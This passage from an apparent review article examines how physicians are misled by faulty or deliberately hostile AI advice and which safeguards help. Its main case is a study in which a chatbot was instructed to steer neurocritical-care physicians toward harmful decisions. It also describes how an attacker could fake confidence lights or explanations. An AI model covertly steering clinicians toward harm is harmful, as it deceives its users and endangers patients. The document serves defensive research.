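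The most direct test of an attack is *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint that Barrit and colleagues posted on 7 October 2026. It has not yet been peer reviewed.

The 225 physicians came from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. All had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and other neurological emergencies. They made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymized cases from that field with an AI's help. Each physician used the same model in two conditions without knowing it. In one, the model had instructions to steer them towards correct options, and in the other, towards harmful ones. Expert consensus determined which options were correct and which were harmful.

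| | Aligned AI | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Neither (the remainder) | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The percentages come from 2,485 decision points, about 11 per physician. After statistical adjustment, the hostile AI raised the rate of harmful decisions by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51), so chance is not a plausible explanation. Differences in skill between physicians are not a plausible explanation either, because each physician used both versions.

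The physicians avoided the harmful option 51% of the time, close to the 50% rejection rate in the invented attack. But about half of the decisions that avoided it were still incorrect.

Only two of the 225 physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision with the hostile AI, 49 reported something unusual about it, but they may have noticed too late or taken what they saw for an ordinary error. A hospital that relied on these physicians to report a compromised chatbot would have received few clear warnings.

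One weakness of the comparison is that the aligned AI steered physicians towards the right answer. The fall in correct decisions from 83% to 25% therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. If physicians would have made harmful choices 10% of the time on their own, the hostile AI would have raised that rate by 39 percentage points rather than 47, which is still a very large effect. The decisions were also sequential. A physician misled about a diagnosis may then choose a treatment that fits it, so a single deception may have led to more than one harmful decision.

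Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA*. About 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants judged how likely it was that patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were 73% accurate. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients.

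So the bad advice lowered accuracy about four times as much as the good advice raised it. Even so, clinicians would do worse on average with AI than without it only if biased predictions made up more than about a fifth of all cases, and a selective attack could affect far fewer cases than that.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Doctors who understand how language models fail might be harder to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what the models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

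Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) and conventional references. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which doctor was in which group graded the answers.

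Doctors who saw the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages cover all six cases, three of which came with good advice. If the whole difference arose in the three flawed cases, the planted errors lowered the share of correct first-choice diagnoses in those cases by about 37 percentage points. Consulting the AI was also optional. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups did so, so some doctors in the group assigned flawed advice presumably never saw the errors.

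The 20 hours of training wasn't enough to protect the doctors in this trial, but it may still have helped. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested 27 radiologists with three levels of experience. The radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each image, the researchers chose a category and presented it as an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

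The table combines the study's results with details of the groups from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
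| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestion was correct, but more experienced readers did better when it was wrong. The difference was largest when the supposed AI suggested a higher category than the true one, which inexperienced readers were especially likely to accept. Such errors tend to lead to unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers.

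The inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten, so it made sense for them to follow the AI. A reader who copied every suggestion on the 40 test mammograms would have been right 70% of the time. Based on the figures in the table, the inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%. Deferring to the AI can therefore improve a doctor's average accuracy and still leave her with no protection against an attacker who controls when the AI is wrong.

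Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists without AI, so some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been difficult anyway. The very experienced group also had only five members, too few for a precise estimate of how much experience helps.

When AI fails to flag a cancer, the radiologist has no wrong category to disagree with. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of this kind of error. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, possibly because they stopped looking when the AI flagged nothing.

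*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the mammography experiments and the trial in Pakistan, and concluded that this kind of evidence comes from single or design-limited studies and does not establish how large the harm is or how long it lasts. That is fair for the exact percentages, but the direction of the effect is harder to doubt because different teams found it with different tasks and different kinds of AI.

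### Doctors who could see whether patients recovered

In the diagnosis experiments, doctors who accepted bad advice didn't find out what happened to the patient. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would correct a faulty AI if they could see the results of their decisions.

The participants, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, imagined treating a made-up disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to the drug and 30 less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

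In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Doctors treated 89% of the patients the AI had labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both groups was 50, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

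Following the label could make it seem accurate. At these treatment rates, a typical doctor would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only about 14 of the others. The gap exists only because she followed the label when deciding whom to treat. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

The second experiment, with 118 doctors, used a drug that did nothing. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was zero. The doctors rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. They had given it to 78% of the first group and 37% of the second, and those who gave more doses tended to rate it more effective. They had seen many patients take the drug and recover, and apparently gave too little weight to those who recovered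 without it.

This result matters for hospitals that hope to detect a compromised AI from patient outcomes. If the AI influences who gets treated, it also influences which recoveries a doctor sees, so those recoveries are not an independent check on the AI, even though an attacker can't fake them by editing a file. Comparing the AI's recommendations with outcomes then requires full records and some statistics, rather than a busy doctor's impression.

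Vinas and colleagues also asked the doctors in the first experiment how reliable they thought the AI was. Doctors who trusted it more did not follow its labels significantly more often, so a survey of attitudes may not identify the staff who most need help.

The doctors may have had good reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them that the AI was experimental, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* acknowledges that the experiments cannot fully separate bias from reasonable deference. It argues that deference might explain whom the doctors treated, but not their ratings, which they should have based on the recoveries they had seen. That argument is convincing for the useless drug. However, the experiments don't show that a label has more influence because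 it comes from an AI. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern in members of the public, although its instructions did not attribute the classification to an AI.

### Doctors who examined the patient first

A simulation of intensive care produced a much more encouraging result. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses on a mock ward round of six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient was a mannequin with a bedside chart, a handover note and a vital-signs monitor, and a researcher played the nurse. The physician examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, before seeing the AI's recommended doses. The physician could then revise the prescription, and said whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the AI's doses automatically.

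For two of the six patients, the AI recommended a dangerously high or low dose. The physicians stopped 83% of these recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the physician asked for a second opinion, assuming the colleague would have rejected the dose.

Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the physicians knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on patients in real time. Most importantly, they had already committed to a dose, so a bad recommendation stood out against their own. By contrast, the doctors in the drug experiments saw the AI's label before deciding.

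The eye-tracking data suggest that the physicians relied on that first judgement. They looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe (an average of 960 fixations, compared with 700 for safe advice), but they did not look significantly more at the AI's explanation, or go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient to check. Relying on their first judgement worked because it was sound, but a falsified chart could have misled them before the AI's advice appeared.

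Rejecting a recommendation also didn't mean that it had no influence. After unsafe advice, the physicians' own vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. (Fluid doses moved less after unsafe advice than after safe advice.)

The physicians' caution also led them to stop 29% of the safe recommendations. In the invented hospital, where 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, physicians who behaved like this would stop about 17 of the wrong ones and 284 of the safe ones. A hospital might accept that in intensive care for a few days during a suspected attack, but probably not all year.

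### Whether experience protects

Barrit and colleagues found no clear link between clinical experience and protection from wrong AI advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right despite a wrong suggestion. A third team, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, attributed the most protection to experience. According to Columbia DBMI, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. When the AI was wrong, its explanations lowered the public's accuracy by about 21%, but the physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors.

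These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different people. Xu's team compared doctors with students and the public, while Barrit and colleagues compared specialists with one another, all working in their own field. Medical training could make a large difference while another ten years of practice adds little.

However, Dratsch and colleagues' figures don't fit that explanation very well. Accuracy with wrong suggestions rose by only 5 points between five and 13 months of experience, then by 21 points between 13 months and almost 11 years. The most experienced group had five people, so this pattern could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the benefit of experience runs out early.

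Xu suggests that experience helps because an expert can compare the AI's explanation with what she already knows, whereas a novice treats the explanation as part of the evidence. The drug experiments fit this account. The doctors had an average of more than ten years' experience, but the disease was fictional, so they had no relevant knowledge to draw on, and they made the same mistakes as the public. The account also suggests that experience might fail against a hostile chatbot, because an attacker can choose bad advice that mostly fits what experts know. Nobody has tested this directly, but the physicians in Barrit and colleagues' experiment did have relevant knowledge, and it was not enough on its own.

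Even where experience helps, it doesn't help enough to serve as the main defence. Given 100 wrong suggestions, the least experienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study would misclassify about 80 mammograms, and the most experienced about 55. Both groups fall far short of the 96% rejection rate needed to contain the invented attack.

Junior doctors can also compensate for what they don't know by asking for a second opinion. In the intensive care simulation, they stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations without help, not significantly fewer than their seniors did. But they wanted a second opinion in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for seniors. Counting those requests, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. A hospital may therefore gain more from making it easy to ask a colleague at night than from reserving the AI for its most experienced staff.

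### Conversations, single suggestions and chosen errors

The experiments differed in what the AI gave the clinician and in how often it was wrong.

| Experiment | Form of advice | How often it was wrong | Result with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrit and colleagues | Conversation | Throughout the hostile condition, at targeted decisions | 25% of decisions correct |
| Trial in Pakistan | Optional written recommendation | 3 of 6 cases | 76% of first-choice diagnoses correct, across all six cases |
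| Dratsch and colleagues | One category per mammogram | 12 of 40, after 10 correct ones | 20% to 46% of categories correct |
| Vinas and colleagues | One label per patient | Labels had no relation to the drug's effect | "Highly sensitive" patients treated 34 to 42 points more often |
| Intensive care simulation | One set of doses per patient | 2 of 6 patients | 83% of unsafe recommendations stopped |

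Conversation may be more dangerous than a single suggestion, given how much damage the hostile chatbot did. There is good reason to expect this, because a chatbot can respond to a doctor's doubts, whereas a BI-RADS category stays the same however much the radiologist doubts it.

But the table doesn't prove this, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, the plausibility of the errors and the timing of the advice. Single suggestions misled most of the radiologists but few of the intensive care physicians, so the form of the advice can't be the only thing that matters. A proper test would give similar doctors the same wrong advice in both forms, and none of these experiments did that.

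The evidence about targeted errors is a little stronger, because the attack made physicians' mistakes both more common and far more likely to be harmful. With the aligned AI, 17% of their decisions were not correct, and about one in eight of those was harmful. With the hostile AI, 75% were not correct, and about two thirds of those were harmful.

Comparing the hostile and aligned chatbots doesn't show how targeted errors differ from random ones, because the aligned chatbot was meant to give correct advice. The biased models in the *JAMA* experiment come closer to an ordinary fault, since they made the same kind of mistake about every patient of a certain type. They lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, much less than the 58-point gap between the hostile and aligned chatbots, but much of that contrast could come from the experiments' different tasks and baselines. The hostile chatbot was also given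 harmful targets that experts had agreed on, and a real attacker would need comparable medical knowledge to choose targets equally well.

### What the clinicians were missing

Most of these experiments gave doctors fewer ways to check the AI than they would have at work. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes the neurocritical care cases as written, so the physicians had no patient to examine. On a ward they could shine a light in the patient's eyes, repeat a blood test or order another scan. The 49% rate of harmful decisions may therefore overstate the rate at the bedside. Physicians caught far more of the errors in the intensive care simulation, which provided a mannequin, a chart and a monitor. These independent sources may have helped, but the extreme doses may explain the difference just as well.

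The experiments also mostly left out colleagues. *Do as AI say*, an earlier web-based study of how physicians respond to advice, lists as a limitation that such a tool cannot easily recreate the back-and-forth of doctors discussing a patient. A pharmacist or a senior nurse might question a harmful treatment that the doctor has accepted, but colleagues can also spread an error. In the intensive care simulation, the researcher playing the nurse tried to talk each physician out of their decision about one of the unsafe recommendations. Thirty-six of the 38 kept to their decision, but two junior physicians who had stopped the dose changed their minds and allowed it.

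The participants also had nothing at stake. A doctor with a real patient may take more care than one with a questionnaire, but she also faces consequences for disagreeing with the AI that the participants did not, such as the paperwork and possible liability in Toro-Tobon's thyroid example. It is hard to say which difference matters more, so nobody can simply adjust the results up or down to predict behaviour in a hospital.

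Finally, the researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong. Bad advice made up about a third of the recommendations in the intensive care simulation and half in one arm of the trial in Pakistan. Participants who see errors that often could become suspicious. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test how a doctor responds to one bad recommendation after months of good advice.

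## Trials of ways to help clinicians verify AI advice

Clinicians miss many AI errors when nothing prompts them to look. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians spotted only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Researchers have tested several ways to help clinicians catch more errors, including warning lights and requiring doctors to write their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

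A good remedy helps clinicians tell wrong advice from right, rather than making them more suspicious of all advice. Suppose a warning leads a doctor to reject an extra 10 of every 100 recommendations, whether right or wrong. In the invented hospital, where 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, she would reject two more wrong recommendations and 98 more right ones. To distinguish better judgment from general suspicion, a trial has to measure how doctors respond to both good and bad advice.

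### A warning light next to the advice

A behavioural nudge changes how software presents a choice without removing any options. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of one with 72 physicians already trained in using language models. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

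The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it is sometimes wrong. The second was a percentage rating and a traffic light for the particular recommendation. According to the trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each give the recommendation a confidence rating, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

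Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The graders did not know which group each physician was in. The cues therefore probably helped, but the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. The trial can't show how much each cue contributed, because the same physicians saw both.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If the cues had only made physicians trust all advice less, scores would probably have fallen on the three cases with good advice, so an overall gain suggests that physicians became more selective. This evidence is indirect, because a physician can ignore good advice and still reach the right answer. If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. In the earlier trial in Pakistan, planted errors lowered the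 average score by 14.0 points, so cues like these might recover about half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

Using several models gives the light some protection against an attack. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, and the three models rate a bad recommendation at 65%, 70% and 75%. The average is 70%, so the light is red. If an attacker controls the model that gave 65% and makes it report 100%, the average rises to about 82% and the light turns orange. The light can't turn green unless the other two models also give 100%.

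The protection is weaker if the models tend to miss the same errors, which is a real possibility here because GPT-5.1 is rating advice from ChatGPT-5.1. It fails altogether if the attacker controls the screen or has altered the patient's record, which all three models read. The light, like the approval screen for the anticoagulant order, should run on software that the advising AI cannot change.

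### Writing down a diagnosis first

A doctor who has written "heart failure" before the AI suggests pneumonia can see that the two diagnoses differ. If she reads the AI's answer first, she may never consider heart failure. A written diagnosis is also harder to forget, or to misremember as closer to the AI's.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared consulting an AI before and after answering. The 70 participants were US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group of 43 answered each case with conventional resources, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers. The other 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The AI was GPT-4 with custom instructions to compare its reasoning with the physician's and criticise both.

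| Workflow | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's first answer, before AI | 75% | not compared |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Writing an answer first took 57 seconds longer per case. That difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, that would add 19 to 31 minutes.

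These results are to be expected when the AI is better than the doctors. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so a physician could raise her score by copying its answers. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial measured the drawbacks of forming an independent opinion but not how well it protects against bad advice. Some physicians who wrote an answer first still switched to a worse one. In 12 of the 146 cases (8%), the score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after the physician consulted the AI.

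Whether clinicians should write down their own answer first depends on how often the AI's advice is bad. Suppose that doing so lowers accuracy by 3 points when the advice is good and raises it by 30 points (an invented figure) when it is bad. It would then improve average accuracy only if more than one recommendation in 11 was bad. A hospital with a good AI would probably give up a little average accuracy in exchange for protection against bad advice, and might reasonably require a written first answer only for decisions where a mistake could kill someone.

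Two experiments give some idea of how much it helps clinicians to decide before seeing the AI's advice. In the intensive care simulation, physicians chose a dose before seeing the AI's and then stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but those doses were extreme and every physician worked in the same order. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders directly in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, with the AI's suggestion shown either before or after the physicians gave their own answer. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders.

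Xu told Columbia DBMI that physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The share of "deferential" physicians rose by 19 percentage points, which is roughly four people, because each of the experiment's eight groups had only about 19 physicians. Physicians counted as deferential if they misdiagnosed every case that the AI misdiagnosed. Without AI, these physicians put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so someone who ignored the AI completely would miss two such cases in a row about 78% of the time and would usually count as deferential. The abstract of the *Nature Medicine* version, which Stanford lists, is more cautious than the preprint and says that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

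The finding that wrong advice did not harm these physicians' accuracy is also less reassuring because their starting accuracy was so low. Only 11.5% of their diagnoses were right to begin with, so there were few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change.

A physician's first opinion can also bias the AI, as it did in Lopez and colleagues' tests. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' second-opinion group pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had been instructed to disregard the physician's input and produce an independent list of diagnoses. But in a sample of 29 of those cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the physician's answer. To avoid this, the physician has to write her answer where the AI can't read it until it has given its own.

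Keeping that record outside the AI could also help a hospital notice an attack. The hospital could count how often doctors change their first answer after consulting the AI, and look for an unusual rise in changes towards one drug or diagnosis. But a doctor's first opinion is little help if someone has falsified the patient's medical record.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let clinicians check an AI's reasoning as well as its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or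 step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians recognise and correct the AI's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the AI support only part of that conclusion.

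| What the radiologist saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying text was itself accurate.)

The reasoning helped radiologists reject errors much better than the ranked list did, but no better than having almost no explanation. Its advantage over a bare diagnosis came from elsewhere. Radiologists followed correct advice more often, and GPT-4 itself was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in all three forms or wrong in all three, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. (A statistical adjustment for whether the AI was right did still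 favour it.)

The ranked list was the most harmful format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists see a list of five diagnoses as complete and stop considering others. The format looks safer than it is because doctors are taught to think in such lists.

In the 2023 *JAMA* experiment with deliberately biased models, about half of the clinicians saw image-based explanations along with the models' predictions. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval for the improvement −2.7 to 7.2). Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. Few clinicians have the training to judge whether a model should have relied on one part of an X-ray rather than another.

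Results on overall accuracy are more mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations increased clinicians' trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI, and then only to 88.5% when they also saw explanations.

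Higher average accuracy doesn't show that clinicians reject more bad advice, because explanations may simply persuade them to accept more good advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its trial included only cases in which the AI was right. In such a trial, anything that makes clinicians trust the AI more will look like an improvement.

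### Why a compromised system's explanation is not evidence

How much an explanation should reassure a doctor depends on how often she would see an equally convincing one for wrong advice:

odds that the advice is right, after reading = odds before reading × (chance of a convincing explanation if right ÷ chance of a convincing explanation if wrong)

Suppose 90% of an AI's recommendations are right, which is odds of 9 to 1. If its explanations are convincing three times as often when the advice is right as when it is wrong, a convincing explanation raises the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%. An attacker who controls the explanations can make them equally convincing in both cases, so that a convincing explanation no longer changes the doctor's odds. The 90% figure is also out of date, because it was measured before the attack.

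This can happen without an attacker. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, one model made the diagnosis and a language model then wrote an explanation. In one case, the first model misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, and the language model's explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves as evidence of melanoma. Explanations like this usually supported the wrong answer with real but ambiguous features of the skin, and rarely with invented ones. Members of the public, who did a simpler task, lost 21.1 points of accuracy when a wrong prediction came with a language model's explanation, and 14.6 points when it came without one.

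Ashoo also argues that the explanations doctors read at work are not records of how the model reached its recommendations, because the model generates both in the same way. Even if every citation is real and every sentence defensible, the conclusion may be wrong for the patient. To find out, the doctor may have to read the studies and work through the case herself, which removes much of the reason for using the AI.

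An explanation can still be useful if it directs the clinician to an independent source. She can check a claim such as "The potassium was 6.1 this morning" with the laboratory, whose answer is evidence even if the AI is hostile. This check won't show her what the AI has left out. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check. Showing the laboratory's result next to the recommendation might therefore help more than adding more reasoning, though none of these trials compared the two.

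### Displayed confidence

Many systems show a confidence score next to their advice, which could in principle help clinicians decide what to check more carefully. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, physicians improved most when they saw a diagnosis with a confidence score and no explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with this format. But the format's 8.1-point lead over the language model's explanations could be due to chance, and the experiment did not compare the same diagnosis with and without the score. It therefore can't show whether the score itself helped anyone reject bad advice.

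The nudge trial is better evidence, but its light showed the average confidence of three models rather than the advising model's confidence alone. This matters because a model's own confidence score can stay high when its accuracy falls, as it did with the dental cases in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, and an attacker who controls the software can display any score.

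### Forced pauses and delayed advice

Software can also make people pause before they see or accept the AI's advice, in the hope that they will use the time to think. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested three versions of this idea outside medicine. Participants compared faces, and the software gave no help until they had started the task. Some could then ask for advice, others could ask for a similarity rating, and others saw advice only if their own answer conflicted with the AI's.

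None of the three significantly improved overall performance compared with showing the advice immediately. One reason may be that, when people could choose whether to ask for advice, those who didn't ask did better than those who saw the AI's answer if it was wrong, but worse if it was right. Those who did ask were more likely to follow the advice, right or wrong, than people who saw it automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

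Delaying the advice reduced its influence on people who never asked to see it, but did not make people better at rejecting bad advice once they had seen it. Doctors may behave differently, and a compulsory pause is not quite the same as advice on request. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a ten-second countdown on a prescription would do much against an attack if the doctor has nothing new to look at while she waits.

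### Training in how AI fails

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that doctors with 20 hours of AI-literacy training still followed planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't support Ashoo's claim that the training made no difference to automation bias. The nudge trial can't support that claim either, since everyone in it had at least 10 hours of training. That trial does show that trained physicians can still benefit from on-screen help at the moment they decide.

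To find out what training adds, researchers would have to assign some doctors to take the course later and give both groups the same mix of right and wrong AI advice. A course that mainly teaches doctors that AI makes mistakes could easily lower their trust in all AI advice, including correct advice. Training them to recognise a known type of error might make their distrust more selective, but an attacker can choose a different type.

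### Review by a second clinician

A second clinician can catch an error the first one accepted, unless the same thing misled them both. In Barrit and colleagues' experiment, physicians made the harmful choice in 49% of decisions with the hostile chatbot. If two physicians erred independently at that rate, both would choose the harmful option about 24% of the time. If they read the same persuasive conversation, both could choose it close to 49% of the time. The second clinician should therefore assess the patient before reading the AI's advice or the first clinician's conclusion.

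*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, tested something weaker than this, a scripted challenge from a researcher playing the bedside nurse. Most of the physicians had already stopped the dose, so the challenge could have corrected only a few. It corrected none of them, and the only two physicians who changed their minds had originally stopped the dose. A colleague who argues without having examined the patient adds pressure rather than evidence, and that pressure can move a physician toward or away from the right decision.

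The simulation also recorded requests for a second opinion without providing one, so it can't show how good a colleague's help would be.

Reviewing every decision twice would be expensive. Xu and colleagues suggest asking for a second human opinion when the AI's suggestion significantly alters the clinician's first assessment. This would catch some attacks that change a doctor's mind, but not those that confirm a mistake she has already made. It would also create a lot of work when there is no attack. In Everett and colleagues' second-opinion group, consulting the AI changed the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 64 of 146 cases, raising it in 52 and lowering it in 12. At that rate, a hospital would need at least five reviews for each harmful change it found.

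### What a test against a hostile system would need

None of the trials described here tested these remedies against a hostile AI. The nudge trial and the intensive care simulation used errors that researchers had written beforehand, and the *JAMA* experiment used models with a fixed bias. The trials of consultation order and the radiology experiment used the AI's own mistakes. Barrit and colleagues used a hostile AI but did not test a remedy.

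The difference matters most for remedies that the AI can respond to. A hostile chatbot that learns a doctor's first diagnosis can argue her away from it one step at a time. It could also tell her that the red light is a known fault.

Researchers could test this by repeating Barrit and colleagues' experiment with some physicians writing down their decisions before consulting the chatbot, on a page it can't read, and others seeing a warning light from an independent system. They would need to keep the condition in which the chatbot gives good advice, to check that the remedy didn't just make physicians suspicious of all its advice. The remedy would also have to be very effective. Halving the 49% rate of harmful decisions would still leave about 49 harmful decisions from the 200 wrong recommendations in the hypothetical attack, compared with 8 in normal operation.

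## Field evidence on whether clinicians override AI in routine work

Hospital records cover far more decisions than experiments do, and those decisions involve real patients and ordinary work pressure. But an override log usually shows only whether the clinician followed the software's advice, whereas researchers who plant errors in an experiment know which advice was wrong. None of the workplaces in these studies was known to be under attack, so the records show the habits an attacker would encounter, but not how staff respond to an attack.

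### What an override can mean

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Such alerts don't always use machine learning, but they show how clinicians treat automated advice in a busy clinic. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and clinicians overrode it 742 times (59.6%).

The software also asked clinicians why they overrode it. In 650 of the 742 overrides, they said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, so they were postponing a decision until they knew more rather than rejecting the advice outright. The most common reason, given in 283 overrides, was to repeat the measurement, an independent check that would expose a falsified reading. The log doesn't show how many clinicians went on to do the check.

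It is also hard to say how many of the overrides were right. Some clinicians wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, and others wrote that the decision belonged to another physician. A reviewer with only the chart may be unable to tell whether these reasons justified the override.

### How often clinicians are right to reject AI

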